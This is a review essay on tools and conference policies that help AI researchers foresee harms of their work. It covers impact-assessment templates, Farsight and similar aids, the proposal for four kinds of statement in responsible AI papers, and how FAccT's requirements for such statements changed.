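All but two of the 25 confused the effects of research on society with research integrity or the protection of participants. When asked about harm to society, one described how their team had protected study participants' privacy. Some also wrongly thought their field was exempt because it was theoretical, aimed to do good or was already strictly regulated.

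Most companies held meetings about benefits but had no process for discussing harm. One researcher described talk about harm as "side chatter". Many researchers started thinking about a conference's impact statement only when the deadline was close.

Deng and colleagues revised their template through seven versions with the same researchers and 16 experts, most of whom had worked on impact assessments. The template has 16 questions in four sections, on the project, its intended uses, its potential impact and plans for reducing harm. The impact section asks separately about accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and harm from the intended use. Users can answer the parts of this section in any order, because people in the design sessions kept switching between who might be harmed and how. The experts wanted the template to prompt researchers to plan a response, since in their experience people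 often acknowledged harms without proposing solutions. The final version therefore asks about remedies, but only after the questions about harm, which is largely the order that Buçinca and colleagues recommended.

One expert also said that assessments in their own organisation improved drastically once researchers knew that managers and some top executives would read them.

In the trial, 15 research interns at one large US company had a week to complete the template for a current project. They spent 81 minutes on it on average, and 11 returned to it at least once. The median response was 838 words, compared with 138 for the NeurIPS statements of 2020, though answering 16 questions takes more writing. On a scale of 1 to 5, the interns rated the template 4.07 on average for helping them identify negative impacts. One intern, who worked on technology for blind people, had assumed the technology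 could do no harm, but found unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

All 15 would recommend the template to others, but eight were neutral or disagreed when asked if they would use it again themselves. Some found it too long, and about half were not convinced that it suited their field. One said they would complete it if the team were going to discuss it in a meeting.

These results show that the interns found the template useful, but not that it helped them foresee more harms. The study had no comparison group, and Deng and colleagues chose not to analyse the interns' answers because that would have revealed unpublished research. Interns also face less of the pressure that came up in the interviews, and several said that nothing had been stopping them from considering harms.

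### A controlled comparison

The best evidence that a tool can improve people's own foresight comes from Google. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built on AHA! to make *Farsight*, which works while someone is writing a prompt for a new AI application. It compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and displays a warning if it finds similar reports. A language model then suggests uses for the application, including high-stakes uses and misuses, and goes on to suggest who could be affected and how they could be harmed. The user can edit, delete and add to these suggestions.

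Farsight therefore makes suggestions where AHA! relies on the user. For a program that detects toxic text, Farsight sometimes suggested that a human resources department might use the program to screen job applicants. This suggestion surprised most participants, and it makes the same kind of leap as going from product reviews to suicide prediction. One participant combined two of Farsight's suggested uses, by online moderators and by hate groups looking for recruits, and realised that moderators might receive death threats.

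The study involved 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. They first listed harms that an email summariser could cause, without help. The researchers then assigned them at random, as far as schedules allowed, to use Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a guide that combined Microsoft's advice on harm with a list of harm categories. Afterwards the participants listed harms that an article summariser could cause, again without help.

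People who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms on average than in the first task, those with the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and those with the guide listed 0.14 fewer. Before using a tool, most people started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use the program and for what. This shift was largest with Farsight, but it also occurred in the group with the guide, even though they didn't list more harms.

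The study had only 14 people in each group. They wrote the second list in the same session, so the gain may not last. Wang and colleagues tested whether each group had changed, but did not directly test whether one group improved more than another. They report that expert raters, who did not know which tool people had used, judged the harms no more likely or severe than before. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The study therefore can't establish whether the quality of the lists rose, fell or stayed the same.

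### Stories, brainstorming and past incidents

Other researchers have returned to using stories. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, used AI to write stories about people using tools such as stress monitors and mental health chatbots. Participants who read the stories spread their answers fairly evenly across 17 types of harm. Among participants who did not read them, 79.1% of the answers concerned privacy or well-being. The stories broadened the range of harms people considered, but whether that is an improvement depends on the product, since loss of privacy may be the main danger of a stress monitor.

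*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about developers who believe that responsible AI (RAI) has nothing to do with their work. It proposes "sticky stories" to engage them, whereas most earlier tools offered a checklist or template. These developers resemble the theorists who considered themselves exempt from impact statements, and they probably won't use a tool that they have to choose to open.

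*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) takes up the question that divided the AHA! interviewees. Users helped design its assistant, which works inside Miro, an online whiteboard. The assistant adds one risk at a time, in fewer than ten words, instead of producing a long list for people to sift. The prompt for its language model, GPT-4.1, gives "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good example and "Creates bias in the system" as one that is too vague. Short, specific suggestions should be easier to judge. But each risk must also fit one of six fixed categories, which could narrow people's thinking as Boyarskaya and colleagues feared checklists would.

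Some tools draw on past harms, much as Hullman suggested authors should. BLIP, by Pang, Santy and colleagues, collects and summarises undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. In two studies with 15 computer scientists, participants listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with BLIP than from memory or an online search. *RiskLens* (November 2026), a paper on using incidents to evaluate AI risk, credits BLIP and Farsight with showing the value of giving people real accounts of harm and a chance to reflect.

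Picking the right incidents for a new product is harder. Farsight's users rated its news reports lower than its other features, partly because the incidents often seemed irrelevant to their prompts. Better matching should save developers time and make warnings harder to dismiss, but it can only retrieve incidents that have already happened.

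## Should research on responsible AI state its own possible harms?

Responsible AI research aims to make AI fair, accountable, transparent, ethical or trustworthy, and includes tools that help people foresee harm. These tools also carry risks. For example, product teams could copy AHA!'s examples instead of thinking for themselves. In *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023), Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues argued that researchers in this field should discuss such risks in their own papers.

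Olteanu and colleagues complained that the responsible AI field did not follow its own advice. People who work on responsible AI were among those who called for impact statements, and by 2023 NeurIPS and other general AI conferences had rules on the subject, but the field's own conferences lagged behind. FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, mainly referred authors to the ACM's code of ethics. FORC, a symposium on the foundations of responsible computing, encouraged authors to reflect on similar guidelines. Olteanu and colleagues found nothing about ethics, limitations or impact statements in the call for papers of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms, came closest by asking for a discussion of "ethical impacts and precautions taken". None of the four explicitly asked authors what harm their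 work might lead to, and none offered extra pages or a checklist to encourage them.

Anyone can check those claims against the calls for papers. Olteanu and colleagues also assert that many responsible AI papers do not reflect on possible harm, but they did not count how many. They cite the 2020 paper on failures of imagination, but its small sample came entirely from NeurIPS. Some FAccT authors may have discussed harm in the body of a paper without giving it a heading. The claim is plausible, but "many" could mean a third of the field's papers or nearly all of them.

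### How well-meant research can do harm

A method for making systems fairer can make a system look acceptable when nobody should have built it. Olteanu and colleagues cite a satire on this theme, *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), in which Keyes, Hutson and Durbin examine an algorithmic system that turns elderly people into nutritious slurry. They audit the system for fairness, accountability and transparency and improve it until it does much better on these criteria, though it still turns people into slurry. An auditor who checks only whether the system selects some groups more often than others could approve it once it selects from all groups equally.

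Real cases are less clear-cut. Much of the research on algorithmic fairness grew out of technology for police, prisons and courts. Suppose researchers reduce the racial gap in the errors of a program that predicts who will reoffend. Some defendants may be treated more fairly, but a court may also find it easier to buy the program or keep using it because it can point to the research. Which effect is larger depends on what the court would otherwise have done, and the researchers can't settle that in a paragraph. They can at least mention the second effect, which is easy to forget in a paper that presents a solution.

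A focus on bias can also distract researchers from whether a system works at all. Those who equalise a program's error rates across groups often assume that its predictions are worth having. They may treat the system as the source of an injustice that began elsewhere, or design a fairness method without considering the policies and institutions around it.

Frameworks can also encourage what Olteanu and colleagues call "checkbox culture", a phrase they borrow from a study of fairness toolkits. In such a culture, developers work through the steps without asking why the problem matters or where it came from, and their employer can show that it did something without changing much.

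According to Olteanu and colleagues, responsible AI work often falls on people from marginalised backgrounds, or on practitioners who lack both the time and the training. Some have to look at harmful content, and some take personal risks when they raise concerns. Publishing a new auditing procedure may therefore add to the workload of someone with little power to act on the results.

Olteanu and colleagues base these points on other people's research and present no new data. The examples show that responsible AI work can do harm, but not how often it does. The point about workload is also awkward for their own proposal, which would give researchers in the field several more things to write.

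### What the four statements cover

Olteanu and colleagues want papers to cover four subjects that authors often conflate: ethical considerations, adverse impacts, limitations and the authors' position. They illustrate the difference between the first two with researchers who pay crowd workers to label harmful content, such as threats or graphic violence.

Reading threats all day can distress the workers, so in the ethical considerations statement the authors would explain this concern and what they did about it, such as warning the workers or limiting their hours. They could mention approval from an ethics board, but Olteanu and colleagues don't think that is always enough. They want authors to consider everyone whose autonomy or well-being the research affects, including the people who appear in the data and the researchers and engineers.

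An adverse impact statement covers what could happen when other people use the published work. Even if the researchers treated their own workers well, their paper may lead others to use crowd workers for the same task. A company might copy the method on a much larger scale and leave out the warnings. Authors can also use the statement to suggest ways to notice unintended consequences early or to give the people affected some recourse.

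A discussion of limitations covers weaknesses in the method. In the same example, if all the workers live in one country, they may misjudge what counts as a threat elsewhere. A positionality statement covers how the authors' background, experience and goals shaped the work. Authors who used to work for a social media company might have cared most about removing posts quickly, while authors who had received threats themselves might have cared more about getting help to the victims.

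Thinking about a study's limitations can help identify its adverse impacts. For example, if the workers who labeled the posts all came from one country, a platform that used their labels worldwide might delete harmless posts in other countries. But an author who is asked only for limitations may describe the sample without considering the people whose posts would be deleted.

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* illustrates the difference with two ethics statements for its own study, one labelled effective and the other ineffective. In the ineffective one, the authors report only that they obtained the papers they analysed legally. In the effective one, they worry that researchers will treat their suggested harms as boxes to tick, and so produce more of the formulaic statements that the study criticises. That outcome would be an adverse impact of responsible AI research, in the sense that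 Olteanu and colleagues intend.

Olteanu and colleagues also repeat the AHA! study's advice to list harms before thinking about remedies. They want all four discussions to focus on marginalised and vulnerable people, such as prisoners, migrants and asylum seekers, who may be less able to exercise their rights. Otherwise they leave authors considerable freedom. Authors who believe that their work has no limitations, or that their worldview did not affect it, can simply write that, which lets them avoid the discussion as easily as theorists could at NeurIPS in 2020.

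### The authors' objections to their own proposal

Olteanu and colleagues end their article with an adverse impact statement in which they raise several objections to their own proposal.

Too many requirements could overwhelm researchers, who might then write the statements carelessly or avoid responsible AI research. Olteanu and colleagues suggest that conferences try different formats, as other fields have done. This is only a partial answer, because a shorter form takes less time, but researchers may also put less thought into it.

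They give more attention to the risk to marginalised authors. A positionality statement might reveal something about an author's identity that reviewers hold against them. Readers might also wrongly assume that an author does not belong to a group and dismiss the work, or treat one author as the spokesperson for a whole community. Olteanu and colleagues reply that authors need not disclose their race, gender or other sensitive characteristics, and can write about their discipline and goals instead. That works as long as the choice is free, but authors may feel pressure to describe their identity if most others at a conference do.

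A statement can also reveal who wrote a paper. Reviewers at these conferences are not supposed to know, but they may be able to guess if an author mentions a characteristic that few people in the field share. Olteanu and colleagues leave this problem for the conferences to solve.

They have no answer to the objection most relevant to failures of imagination, which is that authors who share their field's values will probably foresee the harms it already worries about, so the statements may only repeat and reinforce those values. Boyarskaya and colleagues had recommended consulting affected people and outside experts, which would help, but an author can write all four statements without talking to anyone.

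### What FAccT did with the proposal

FAccT adopted much of the proposal for its next conference, in 2024, when Olteanu was one of the programme chairs. In its call for papers, it strongly encouraged authors to include statements on ethical considerations, positionality and adverse impact, and told them to discuss limitations in the main text. It linked to a guidance section with almost the same title as the one in which Olteanu and colleagues describe the four statements. FAccT did not make any of the three statements compulsory, but only authors who covered all three subjects could use an extra page beyond the limit of 14. This was the kind of incentive that Olteanu and colleagues had found missing.

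That year, AAAI, which publishes the AIES proceedings, allowed full AIES papers ten pages of content and one more page for the same statements, on ethical considerations, positionality and adverse impact.

The next FAccT programme chairs, who included Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of the FATE group, addressed the anonymity problem. For the 2025 conference, FAccT told authors to leave positionality statements out of the version for reviewers, and warned that it would reject papers that broke the anonymity rules. Authors could add the statements after acceptance, and FAccT's instructions for final versions set no page limit for them. The rule protects authors from prejudice as well as from identification. But reviewers can no longer consider the authors' position when they judge the work, or ask for a better statement.

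The programme chairs of FAccT (2025) reported that reviewers and area chairs also flagged 45 of that year's 812 submissions for ethical problems. The most common reason was that a study with human participants did not mention review by an ethics committee. This concerns how the authors did their research, so they could fully satisfy the reviewer without thinking about what happens after publication.

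FAccT has since dropped the distinction between the two kinds of statement. In its March 2026 author guide, it still listed ethical considerations and adverse impacts as separate optional statements but explained only the first. That explanation covered both ethical concerns and adverse impacts that authors had "considered and mitigated while conducting the work". In the guide for the 2027 conference, dated August 2026, FAccT merged the two into one optional statement. It still encourages authors to discuss unintended impacts that may follow publication and how they have mitigated them.

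The merger has some advantages. One statement is less work than two, which partly answers the objection about overload. FAccT also now tells authors they should include the statement when they submit, which was only optional in the March guide, so reviewers are more likely to see it. Reviewers can still flag a paper for harms that may result from it.

But an author can now write the whole statement about consent forms and data storage. Most of FAccT's explanation is about matters like these, and the sentence on harm after publication comes last. FAccT also asks for harms and remedies together, against the advice in the 2023 article. An author may therefore leave out a harm they have no remedy for.

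*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI safety research treats anti-Blackness, has a section with the same combined title. It explains that the study used published titles and abstracts and had no human participants. It names one clear risk, that the study might mischaracterise other researchers' work, and immediately describes what was done about it, such as releasing the labels so that others can contest them. It does not discuss how people might misuse the findings. The statement is sensible and more specific than many at NeurIPS, but nearly all of it concerns how the study was carried out and presented. The paper also withholds its positionality statement to keep the authors anonymous, and promises to add it to the final version.

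### The one statement that FAccT requires

FAccT (2025) announced in December 2025 that authors submitting to its 2026 conference must disclose whether and how they used generative AI to prepare the paper. Authors must include this statement even if they used no AI, and FAccT can reject a paper without review if they fail to disclose. The conference allows AI for tasks such as correcting grammar, but not for generating the text.

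Enforcing the rule has been difficult. The programme chairs of FAccT (2026) reported that some reviewers suspected undisclosed AI use and had to spend time on the rule instead of the paper's substance. The chairs still recommended keeping it. Their account of the year, in which FAccT received a record 985 submissions, does not mention adverse impact statements.

FAccT has added a compulsory statement on authors' use of AI, so the risk of overloading authors does not fully explain why it leaves the statement on harm optional. One possible reason is that authors can report their use of AI factually, by naming the tool and the task. A compulsory statement on possible harm is more likely to lead to boilerplate like that NeurIPS received in 2020.

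### What authors wrote about themselves

FAccT's experience with positionality statements gives some idea of what encouragement can achieve. For *Disclosure without Engagement* (2025), Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas analysed every positionality statement in FAccT papers from 2018 to 2024. The statements became much more common in 2024, when the programme chairs recommended them. Barocas belongs to the FATE group, so this is partly a colleague's assessment of a policy that Olteanu helped introduce.

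Schroeder and colleagues are fairly critical. They found some thoughtful statements, but also a pattern of authors disclosing aspects of their identity without discussing how these might have affected the research. They worry that readers will then rely on stereotypes. If authors write only that they are women from Canada, for instance, readers have to guess how that influenced the study.

Some authors also used their identity to excuse choices of method. For example, an American team that interviewed only Americans might attribute this to being American, when they could have recruited people elsewhere. Schroeder and colleagues also noticed that authors rarely reflected on the influence of working in industry. This omission is worrying because an employer may have a direct interest in what its researchers publish, and because authors can disclose a job at a technology company with less personal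 risk than, say, a disability.

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) have had similar trouble with positionality statements. In *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, Singh, Dechant and colleagues reviewed statements from 11 years of papers at CHI, a large HCI conference, and surveyed 75 researchers. They found that people often saw the statements as a box-ticking exercise, and that authors seldom discussed how their position had influenced the research.

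These results suggest that a conference can get many more authors to write a statement by recommending it, but that the recommendation does not ensure much reflection. The results may not fully apply to adverse impact statements, because a statement about harm has to name at least a vague consequence, whereas an author can describe their background truthfully without drawing any conclusion from it. Schroeder and colleagues recommend protecting researchers from the risks of disclosure, helping those whose disciplines have no tradition of writing about themselves, and testing whether measures meant to encourage reflection work.

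Olteanu has since tied this kind of reflection to the quality of research. In *Rigor in AI* (2025), she and a larger group of co-authors argue that rigorous work takes more than using methods correctly. Researchers should also consider how personal beliefs and the norms of their field influence their work, and take care over what they report. Someone who accepts this has a scientific reason to explain a study's assumptions, even if a conference offers no extra page for it. The argument applies less directly to adverse impacts, because a study can meet all these standards and still help somebody do harm.
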